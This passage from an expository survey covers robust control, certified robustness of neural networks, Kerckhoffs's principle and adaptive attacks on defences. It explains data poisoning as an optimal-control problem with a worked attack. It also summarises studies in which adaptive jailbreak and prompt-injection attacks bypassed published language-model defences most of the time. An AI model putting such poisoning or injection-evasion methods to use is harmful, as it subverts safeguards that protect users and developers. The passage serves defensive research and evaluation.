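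Equilibrium theory does not close this gap. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that the game has an equilibrium if it has finitely many states and actions, but that robots move continuously and training may miss an equilibrium that exists. One precaution is to let the opponent learn at a different speed from the controller, so that it stays close to its best response. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this method to train safety filters, and strengthens the opponent by letting it see each control signal before choosing a disturbance. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains controllers for small unmanned aircraft and their opponents in turn.

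A learned opponent can also test a finished controller. Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, assume that the tester knows the machine's physics but can only watch what the controller does. Their program adapts its disturbances in response. For linear systems, they prove that its average shortfall per step, compared with the best fixed rule in a large class, shrinks towards zero. The program did more damage than the disturbance from the H-infinity game on linear systems and a simulated drone. The H-infinity disturbance is a best response to the H-infinity controller, so it can miss weaknesses in other controllers.

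*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) uses the theory to explain why AI agents often carry a skill over to new tasks without the caution that should go with it. It argues that a small change in the task can require a larger change in a safe controller than in an ordinary one. In one example, the system is x′ = 0.25x + u + w, the cost is qx² + u², and q defines the task. For small q, the average-optimal feedback is about −0.27qx and the worst-case-optimal feedback is −1.33qx, so the worst-case feedback is five times as sensitive to q.

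Their theorem compares the greatest sensitivity of each kind of controller, but the factor it guarantees can be less than one. Here the factor is only 0.67, so the theorem does not prove the actual difference. The effect also disappears in the system x′ = x + u + w, where u = −x is worst-case optimal for every positive q, though this system does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Neural networks learned to fly a simulated quadcopter by imitating either a teacher that allowed for harmful forces or one that ignored them. Both kinds of network made small errors on targets they had practised (0.7 and 0.3). On new targets, the error was 194 for networks that imitated the teacher that allowed for harmful forces and 25 for the others. When a small language model learned office tasks from the two kinds of teacher, its errors on new tasks were 26 and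 17, respectively.

### The attacker as the controller

*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) reverses the roles by treating the attacker as the controller and the learning program as the machine being controlled. In data poisoning, the state is the model's current parameters, each training example is a control signal, and the learning rule determines the next state. The attacker minimizes a combination of the size of the changes to the training data, since larger changes are easier to detect, and the distance between the final model and the one the attacker wants.

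Suppose a program estimates an average by moving a tenth of the way towards each new number, and an attacker wants to raise the final estimate by 1 with the smallest sum of squared changes. In a long sequence, the best attack raises the last number by 1.9, the one before it by 1.71 and the one before that by 1.54, with each change 10% smaller than the one that follows it. Earlier changes affect the final estimate less because each later update reduces their effect, so changing every number by the same amount would give a larger sum of squares.

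In the simpler case of evasion, the image is the state, and a single control step adds the change to the pixels. Zhu also considers an attacker who alters the rewards a program receives while it learns which of several options is best. This attacker may want the program to prefer a particular option, not necessarily the worst one, so the game is not zero-sum.

The control view suggests a general defence: limit how far an attacker can steer the learner. The attacks can still be hard to compute, since learning rules are usually nonlinear and an attacker may not know them. Zhu also acknowledges that the setting mostly leaves out game theory. The attacker assumes that the learning rule will not change in response to the attack, much as an engineer assumes that a machine's design will stay fixed.

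## Uncertainty sets and robustness certificates

An engineer who doubts a model can replace it with an uncertainty set, the collection of errors or disturbances that a design must withstand. The set might contain every actuator strength between 90% and 110% of the rated value, or every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one grey level per pixel. A certificate is a proof that no element of the set causes failure, whereas a passed test shows only that the elements tried are safe.

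Suppose two machines affect each other, and their deviations from target change from one step to the next according to

x′ = 0.5x + ay and y′ = 0.5y + bx.

The engineer knows only that a and b lie between 0 and 1. If one is 1 and the other is 0, all deviations die out, so an engineer who raises one coefficient at a time from 0 finds nothing wrong. But if both are 1, two equal deviations grow by half at every step. All deviations die out exactly when ab is below 1/4, so an engineer who can keep both coefficients below 0.5 has a certificate that they will.

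*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains that a certificate for a classifier gives an upper bound on its worst-case loss, while an attack, such as the searches used in adversarial training, gives only a lower bound. If attacks fool a classifier on 20% of images, and 65% of images are both correctly classified and certified, the true worst-case error is between 20% and 35%.

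A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong model may be certified to stay wrong (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified.

### The small-gain theorem

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for stability conditions that did not require a system to be linear or constant over time. The best known is the small-gain theorem, under which a feedback loop of two stable components with worst-case gains g₁ and g₂ is stable if g₁g₂ < 1.

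The proof follows a signal once round the loop. Let e be the signal that enters the first component and w a disturbance from outside. The part of e that has come back round the loop has a size of at most g₁g₂‖e‖, so ‖e‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + g₁g₂‖e‖, and therefore

‖e‖ ≤ ‖w‖ / (1 − g₁g₂).

If the product is 0.5, the signal is never more than twice as large as the disturbance. Zames applies this bound to the signal up to each finite time, which rules out a signal that keeps growing.

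In the two-machine example, a steady input v to the first machine drives x to 2v, and no other input gives a larger gain. The two gains are therefore 2a and 2b. When a and b have the same sign, the theorem requires 4ab < 1, which is the exact condition for stability. When they have opposite signs, the deviations partly cancel and the loop is stable as long as |ab| < 3/4. The theorem still requires |ab| < 1/4 in that case, because gain measures the size of a response but not its sign.

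The engineer treats the designed system and the modelling error, which is everything missing from the model, as two components of a feedback loop. If the designed system has a gain of 4 from the error's output back to its input, the loop is stable for every stable error with a gain below 1/4, whether linear or nonlinear. Lowering the designed system's worst-case gain therefore enlarges the uncertainty set for which stability is guaranteed.

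### Multiplying the gains of layers

An ordinary image classifier has no feedback loop. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds constants and usually replaces negative results with zero, an operation called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU never moves two signals further apart, so a layer's gain is at most the norm of W, the most by which the matrix can stretch any list of numbers. Szegedy and colleagues used this to show that the gain L of the whole network is at most the product of the layer norms.

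Suppose three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 2, so that L is at most 12, and the winning class scores 6 more than the runner-up. A change of length r in the image changes the list of scores by at most 12r. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, in which case it shrinks by √2 times the length of the change. The answer is therefore safe for any change shorter than

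6 / (12√2) ≈ 0.35.

For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for the eight layers with weights. Their product is about 793,000, so a score gap of 6 certifies a radius of about 0.000005, while changing one pixel by a single grey level is a change of 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that although small bounds guarantee that there are no adversarial examples, large bounds do not show that any exist.

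The product is loose partly because the layers' worst directions need not line up. If one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a norm of 2 and the product is 4. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true gain is 1.

The product of the layer norms also doesn't account for the ReLUs. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units that outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. Each layer has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. The true gain is again 1, because the two units have input weights of opposite sign and so are never active together.

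### Structured singular values and quadratic constraints

Control engineers had faced the same looseness. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, which accounts for separate errors staying separate. Suppose a system has two uncertain parts, and it multiplies the second part's output by 10 before feeding it to the first, and the first part's output by 0.1 before feeding it to the second. The system's gain is 10, so the small-gain theorem covers only errors with gains below 0.1, because it has to allow for an error that sends the strong signal straight back to where it came from.

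If the parts are separate, a signal has to pass through both factors, whose product is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The loop is then stable whenever both errors have gains below 1, a set ten times as large. The engineer can find this by changing the units of one signal so that both factors become 1, then applying the small-gain theorem. In larger problems, computing the exact limit is NP-hard, but a search over units gives a safe bound.

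Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer generalised such arguments in 1997 with integral quadratic constraints, which describe a component by quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. For example, when a ReLU's input changes by h, its output changes by an amount p that is no larger than h in magnitude and never has the opposite sign. The inequality p(h − p) ≥ 0 expresses both facts, while a gain of 1 expresses only the first.

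This is enough to find the true gain of the |x| network. If the input changes by h, the first unit receives h and changes by p, while the second receives −h and changes by q. The output changes by p + q, and multiplying out confirms that

h² − (p + q)² = (h − p + q)² + 2p(h − p) + 2q(−h − q).

The square on the right cannot be negative, and the constraints on the two units ensure that the other two terms cannot be either. So |p + q| ≤ |h|, and the gain is at most 1. The proof depends on choosing suitable multipliers, here both 2. A computer can find them by semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. In 2019 Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues used this method to bound the gain of networks with several layers.

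Raghunathan and colleagues had already built a semidefinite certificate for networks with one hidden layer, against attackers who may change each pixel by at most ε. If we knew the slope of every hidden unit, the score would be linear, and its worst change would be easy to calculate. But the slopes depend on the image, so the certificate allows each one to take any value between 0 and 1, even in combinations that no image produces.

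Finding the worst combination is still hard. The problem resembles maximum cut, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. Raghunathan and colleagues borrowed a known approximation for maximum cut, which replaces the list of unknowns y with the matrix yyᵀ and then maximizes over a larger, convex set of matrices. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so the result is a valid upper bound.

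This method also gives a gain of 1 for |x|. The true gain of max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, is 1, but the method gives 2 because it allows both units to be active at once.

The calculation depends only on the weights, so one solution applies to every image. Training can also lower the bound directly. On handwritten digits, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with an ordinary error of 4.2% and proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. They argue that lowering an upper bound is safer than adversarial training, which may steer the network towards weights for which the attacks used in training are weak.

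### Robust optimisation and regularisation

Operations researchers came to uncertainty sets from planning problems. In 1973 Allen Soyster studied linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. He required the solution to satisfy the constraints for all data in given sets. This can be very cautious. If a truck carries 100 parcels of 1 kg, and each might be 0.1 kg heavier or lighter, the planner must leave 10 kg of spare capacity in case every parcel is overweight.

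In the late 1990s, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski showed how to solve many such problems with ellipsoidal sets, which leave out the case where every error is extreme. For the truck, one such set requires a reserve of 3 kg. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of exceeding that reserve is at most about 1%.

Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret found a link with statistics in 1997. They fitted a linear model to data that might contain errors of total size ρ, and minimised the worst-case misfit. For coefficients z, the worst-case misfit equals the ordinary misfit plus ρ√(1 + ‖z‖²). Statisticians add such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in the data, a practice they call regularisation.

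The penalty for a linear classifier follows from the same reasoning. Let the correct label y be 1 or −1, so that the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right. A change δ alters the margin by y(w·δ). Write δ = εu, where u has a size of at most 1. The attacker wants to make −y(w·u) as large as possible. Its maximum is called the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, and it is the same for both labels because the attacker can reverse u. The worst margin is therefore

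y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\*.

The dual norm depends on how we measure the change. The first section's limits on total length and on each pixel are two special cases. As an example, we use w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1.

| Limit on the change | Dual norm of w | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Length at most 0.1 | Length of w, 5 | 0.5 |
| Each number changes by at most 0.1 | Sum of absolute weights, 7 | 0.7 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 0.1 | Largest absolute weight, 4 | 0.4 |

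An input with a margin of 0.6 has a certificate in the first and last cases and can be attacked in the middle case. So for linear classifiers, a certificate exists whenever an attack does not.

In 2009, Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor reinterpreted the support vector machine, a popular linear classifier that minimises the sum of the hinge losses, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on the size of the weight vector w. They proved that a penalty of c‖w‖\* is exactly equivalent to preparing for an attacker who may move the training examples by a total distance of up to c.

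Moving an example by a distance d raises its loss by at most d‖w‖\*, so an attacker who can move the examples by a total distance c can add at most c‖w‖\*. If no linear boundary separates the two classes, at least one example is always on the wrong side, and the attacker reaches the maximum by moving that example the full distance c. The equivalence fails if each example has its own limit, because moving examples with large margins then adds no loss.

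Szegedy and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they increased the penalty on the weights of a linear digit classifier by a factor of 10,000, the average change needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but its test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%.

### Adaptive controllers outside their set

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that a correct stability proof can be badly misleading if the real machine lies outside the set the proof assumes. They studied adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation. Other researchers had recently proved several such controllers stable for machines with unknown coefficients, provided the engineer knew how many state variables the machine had.

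In Rohrs's example, the assumed machine follows dy/dt = −y + 2u. Feedback of the form u = −ky is stable for every positive k, so a higher gain seems harmless. The real machine has an additional fast component, about fifteen times quicker than the part in the model. With it, the loop is stable only if

31 × 259 > 229 + 458k,

which means that k must stay below about 17.03.

The adaptive controller's design didn't account for this limit. A small persistent disturbance at the output, even a constant one, produced errors that could not be removed, so the controller kept raising the gain until the loop became unstable. A command containing a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second had the same effect. At that frequency the real machine responds half a cycle late, so each correction reinforces the error.

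An engineer using a fixed gain k could have foreseen the instability by including the fast component in the uncertainty set. The small-gain theorem, applied frequency by frequency, then certifies stability for k up to about 17.02. But Rohrs and colleagues found that the adaptive controller's adjustment mechanism had infinite gain, so the theorem could not certify that controller against any modelling error, however small.

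### Certified networks in 2025 and 2026

A complete verifier either proves a property of a network or finds a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLUs, but good programs often avoid the worst case. They first compute a quick bound. If it is inconclusive, they split the problem into two cases, one where a particular unit is active and one where it is inactive. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x), one split at x = 0 reduces the bound on the gain from 2 to its true value of 1.

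Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025 and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. The 2026 main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems, including collision avoidance for aircraft, malware detection and image classification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

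We can learn little from these totals about how robust the networks are, because a counterexample also counts as a solution. Ladner and colleagues give certified accuracies for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 5% of the 60,000 cases undecided. One CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% with 6.6% undecided, and a wider one had 60.3% with 14.3% undecided. Their true robust accuracies could therefore be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%, so we cannot tell which network is more robust.

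Another approach is to build networks for which the product of the layer norms is tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each layer then has a gain of at most 1, and the tightness of the product does not depend on worst directions lining up across layers. The certificate needs only the score gap from a single run of the network, and the network is trained to make that gap large. The largest LipNeXt network has two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its certified accuracy at radius 1 is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind.

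The table gives the best certified accuracy from each source for several limits. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 per pixel | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |
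| CIFAR-10 | Length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The limits differ greatly in severity. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a change of length 36/255 spread evenly across them alters each by 0.65 of a grey level. The limit of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every number by eight grey levels. At that limit, the best adversarially trained network keeps about 74% accuracy under the strongest standard attacks, about twice the best certified figure in the table. Some of the difference may be real vulnerability that the attacks don't expose, and some comes from training networks to be easy to certify.

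Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies described earlier, also works by limiting a gain. Brau and colleagues show that after a suitable rescaling of the vote shares, the smoothed score has a gain of at most 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, a class that beats the runner-up by 90% to 10% is safe within a radius of 0.64. The guarantee applies to any underlying classifier, but it holds only with high probability because the program estimates the vote shares from samples.

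None of these methods yet gives comparable guarantees for large transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so no finite bound on their gain holds for all inputs. Verifiers can still bound the gain near a particular input, but the two networks in the 2026 competition's benchmark for image-classifying transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

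Certificates can also fail because of the software that computes them. Brau and colleagues describe a check of one widely used certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, it certified a model on 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way of computing a layer's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and overestimates the certified radius. Methods that approach it from above avoid this error. Rounding can still invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its guarantee depend on the arithmetic of the whole process.

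## The attacker who knows the design

In the arbitrarily varying channel, the jammer knows every code the sender might use, but not which one was drawn at random. Cryptographers have separated a known design from a secret key in this way since the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for years. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy, so that no harm is done if the enemy captures it. Another is that the correspondents must be able to memorise the key and change it whenever they like.

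Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key. If many officers carry a secret dictionary, the enemy may capture a copy whenever one of them fights. The French army relied on such a dictionary at the time, and Kerckhoffs thought the risk of capture was reason enough to give it up. His rule did not apply to a few people exchanging letters for a short time, who could use many other methods.

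Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the rule into the mathematical assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a secrecy system as a family of ways to scramble a message, one for each key. The enemy knows the family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender picked. A system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows everything the receiver knows.

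Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, although codebreakers often don't. He defended this assumption in two ways. First, uncertainty about the design can be counted as part of the key. If the enemy can't tell which of 1,000 equally likely designs the sender is using, that adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits to the key. The sender could get the same protection by adding ten random bits to the key, and could replace those bits after a leak. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the enemy will probably find out the system eventually. Shannon compared this to game theory, where the opponent is assumed to discover the player's strategy.

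### Three claims and the reasons for them

People use Kerckhoffs's principle to support three different claims: that security must not depend on a secret design, that designers should publish their designs, and that keeping a design secret is worthless. Kerckhoffs argued for the first claim, came close to the second, and did not make the third. He wrote that the army should accept only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy. He added that officers who had studied codebreaking would avoid the mistakes that reveal keys.

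The argument against depending on a secret design is that designs leak and keys are easier to replace. Kerckhoffs gave an example of a leak from Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. More recently, a former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the researcher Steven Bellovin that the agency's computer security centre assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

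Some designs stay secret much longer. The encryption algorithms of TETRA, a radio standard used by many police forces, were secret from the 1990s until Dutch researchers extracted them from a radio and reported their findings in 2023. One algorithm reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which cuts the number of keys an attacker must try by a factor of about 280 trillion. Secrecy had kept most outside experts from finding this weakness, and users kept relying on the algorithm.

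Kerckhoffs doubted that an army could change its keys reliably during a long campaign. Some officers argued that orders matter for only three or four hours, so a weak cipher would do if the key changed often. Kerckhoffs replied that once the enemy has solved one message, it can immediately read every other message in the same key. Replacing a design is even harder than changing keys. After finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, OpenAI and Anthropic moved up their own switch to newer methods by several years, to 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The switch will still take months, while a computer can generate a new key in a fraction of a second.

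The case for publishing a design rests on a separate premise, that public scrutiny finds flaws, but publication does not guarantee scrutiny. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for attacks on published cryptographic constructions and found eight that failed at their stated parameters or claims. The agents found no attack on three other targets.

A large agency can also do much of the scrutiny in private. The NSA kept its cipher Skipjack classified until 1998. Outside cryptographers soon attacked a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but they found no attack on the full cipher faster than trying every key. An organisation can therefore build a system as though the enemy knew the design and still keep that design secret.

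### What a secret design is worth

Secrecy can make an attacker's work harder. In the Second World War, British commanders held back chaff for more than a year because they feared that Germany would copy it. When they first used it, over Hamburg in July 1943, they lost only 12 of 791 bombers. German defences adapted over the following months. Chaff has no key that its users can change, so much of its advantage depended on surprise.

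*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that classifiers, too, are harder to attack when the information attackers usually work from is hidden, but that an attacker who adapts can get around this. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues provide a rough measure of the benefit. They attacked a language-model defence that compares the model's normal behaviour with its behaviour under a hidden test instruction. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy stopped about one attack in five. That benefit would disappear once the attacker read the published description.

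An operator may reasonably want that benefit, even though it means less outside scrutiny. But the benefit should not count towards the defence's measured security, because the operator can't know how long it will last.

### What plays the part of the key in a classifier?

A classifier's weights determine how it behaves, so they are part of the design, but a company may keep them secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a secret is legitimate if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it.

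A good cipher's key is easy to replace and hard to work out from the cipher's output, at least for attackers with limited computing power. A neural network's weights are harder to protect because replacing them means training the network again, and every answer reflects them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes attackers who know only the learning algorithm and use the classifier's answers to train a substitute.

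Even newly trained weights may offer little protection. Decrypting a message with the wrong key normally produces gibberish, but two networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. If the attacker's substitute and the real classifier are both linear, with weight vectors of equal length and a cosine of 0.8 between them, a change designed for the substitute has 80% of its intended effect on the real classifier. The attacker then needs a change only 25% larger. If retraining produced an unrelated weight vector, the change would work no better than random noise. But both classifiers must recognise the same objects, so their weights can't be unrelated, which makes a classifier close to what Shannon would call a system with one key.

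Keyed defences, described earlier, add a separate secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) explicitly follows Kerckhoffs by assuming an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data but not the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) takes the same approach, but changing its key means retraining the model.

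Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a secret if the attacker knows its distribution, though attackers can often average over it, as described earlier. A fixed secret vector added to every output is not acceptable, because anyone who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the observed output to recover the vector.

Some recent tests treat a model's weights as the secret key. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. This adversary model is sensible when a company keeps the weights private, but not when anyone can download them.

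Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy knows a cipher's design but not the receiver's key. A white-box test gives the attacker more, because the defender of a classifier without randomness has no secret. We should therefore expect defences for classifiers to fail more often than ciphers do.

### Adaptive attacks on image classifiers

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without such attacks "of very limited utility". A defence that stops existing attacks may only have made those particular attacks work badly.

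Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. Six were much less effective than believed even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. All ten failed against attacks tailored to them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial images of digits made without regard to it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed against the undefended network.

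The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. All were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a proof. Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change an image to raise the loss fastest. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient missing, random or misleading. This stopped the usual search but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The two defences that did not hide the gradient used adversarial training.

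Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, using well-known tools. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one.

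Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and left out those they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. The failure of all thirteen is therefore not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. However, they reported every defence they initially selected. They did not try to reduce every classifier's accuracy to zero.

### Defences for language models

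Language models face two related attacks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model working for another person will follow them.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against these attacks, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one specially trained model, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attacks 96%. The most resistant of four detectors still let through 71% of attacks. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing time, and they caution that the figures for different defences are not directly comparable. They think detectors are still useful against unsophisticated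 attackers.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier in 2025, when Qiusi Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published defences against prompt injection, each more than half the time.

| Study | Defences tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | Detectors of adversarial images | 10 | All broken |
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | Image classifiers | 9 | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
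| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | Image classifiers and detectors | 13 | All broken, some only partly |
| Zhan and colleagues (2025) | Language models, prompt injection | 8 | All broken |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | Language models, jailbreaks and prompt injection | 12 | All broken, fully or substantially |

Searching for attacks does not find all of them. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods successfully, but their search succeeded in only 69% of a selected set of cases, while human participants between them succeeded in all of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break image defences on their own.

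Newer work has found the same weakness in other kinds of defence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a layered defence for language models that look up documents before answering, and finds that someone who has read its specification can defeat it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attacks that try to infer what data developers used in training. One defence reduced a naive attack's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but an adapted attack scored 0.694. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a defence whose designers had tried many variations of an attack, but not the combination of two changes that later exposed the defence's weakness.

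How long a test lasts also matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so a 200-round test would have missed the failures. A defence that filtered the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports another success, in which adaptive attackers, including an insider with full information, could not get the system to authorise a single forbidden action. The adaptive test covered only 30 scenarios, but the researchers also checked the guarantee by exhaustive enumeration. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, the defences that survive tend to rely on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

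For image classifiers, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability to large models.

### How ciphers earn trust

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers to propose a new US encryption standard. Fifteen public designs entered the first round in 1998, and competing teams had a strong incentive to attack one another's work. Cryptographers found a weakness in one design, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST narrowed the designs to five in 1999 and chose the winner, now the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2000. Later contests for other kinds of cryptography, and some for breaking watermarks, also invited public attacks.

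Cryptanalysts also learn from attacks on weakened versions of a cipher. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds of scrambling, and in July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on a seven-round version. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) puts the improvement at 200 to 800 times, though the attack still needs an impractical amount of chosen data. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. Attacks like this let users see the safety margin shrink long before the full cipher is in danger. Tests of machine-learning defences seldom give such warning, and a single paper can show that a defence that seemed nearly perfect is nearly useless.

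The same model found a flaw in HAWK, a candidate in NIST's current contest for digital signatures. It recovered the key of a deliberately weak test version in under four hours. For a full-strength version, Aumasson reports that the estimated security fell from 128 bits to at most 108, so an attack would take about a million times less computation but would still be impractical. Such contests are meant to find flaws like this before people depend on the design.

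Years of failed attacks are evidence of security but not proof. SIKE, an encryption scheme submitted to NIST in 2017, survived almost five years of public study. In 2022 two researchers found an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

The closest parallel in machine learning may be the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published and invited others to attack. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47% in 2018, and a stronger set of attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein lowered this only to 44% in 2020. Cryptographers look for this kind of record, but the network still failed on more than half of the attacked inputs, a failure rate they would not accept in a cipher.

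Open evaluation also raises the question of when to publish an attack. Kerckhoffs described how to break ciphers then in use, and argued that this did not make him a bad citizen, because foreign enemies could exploit the same weaknesses. In late November 2026, Anthropic also published new methods that a future quantum computer could use against two encryption standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three companion papers supported the security of such systems.

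OpenAI and Anthropic have been more guarded about weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reports that the companies found these separately while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and restricted access. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that US officials said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Withholding details gives users time to replace vulnerable systems, but only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the US are also doing research.

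## Security games against attackers with limited computation

A cipher that has survived years of public attack may still be broken by a method nobody has tried. Shannon showed that some ciphers are impossible to break, even for an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, but their users have to share very long keys.

### Perfect secrecy and its cost

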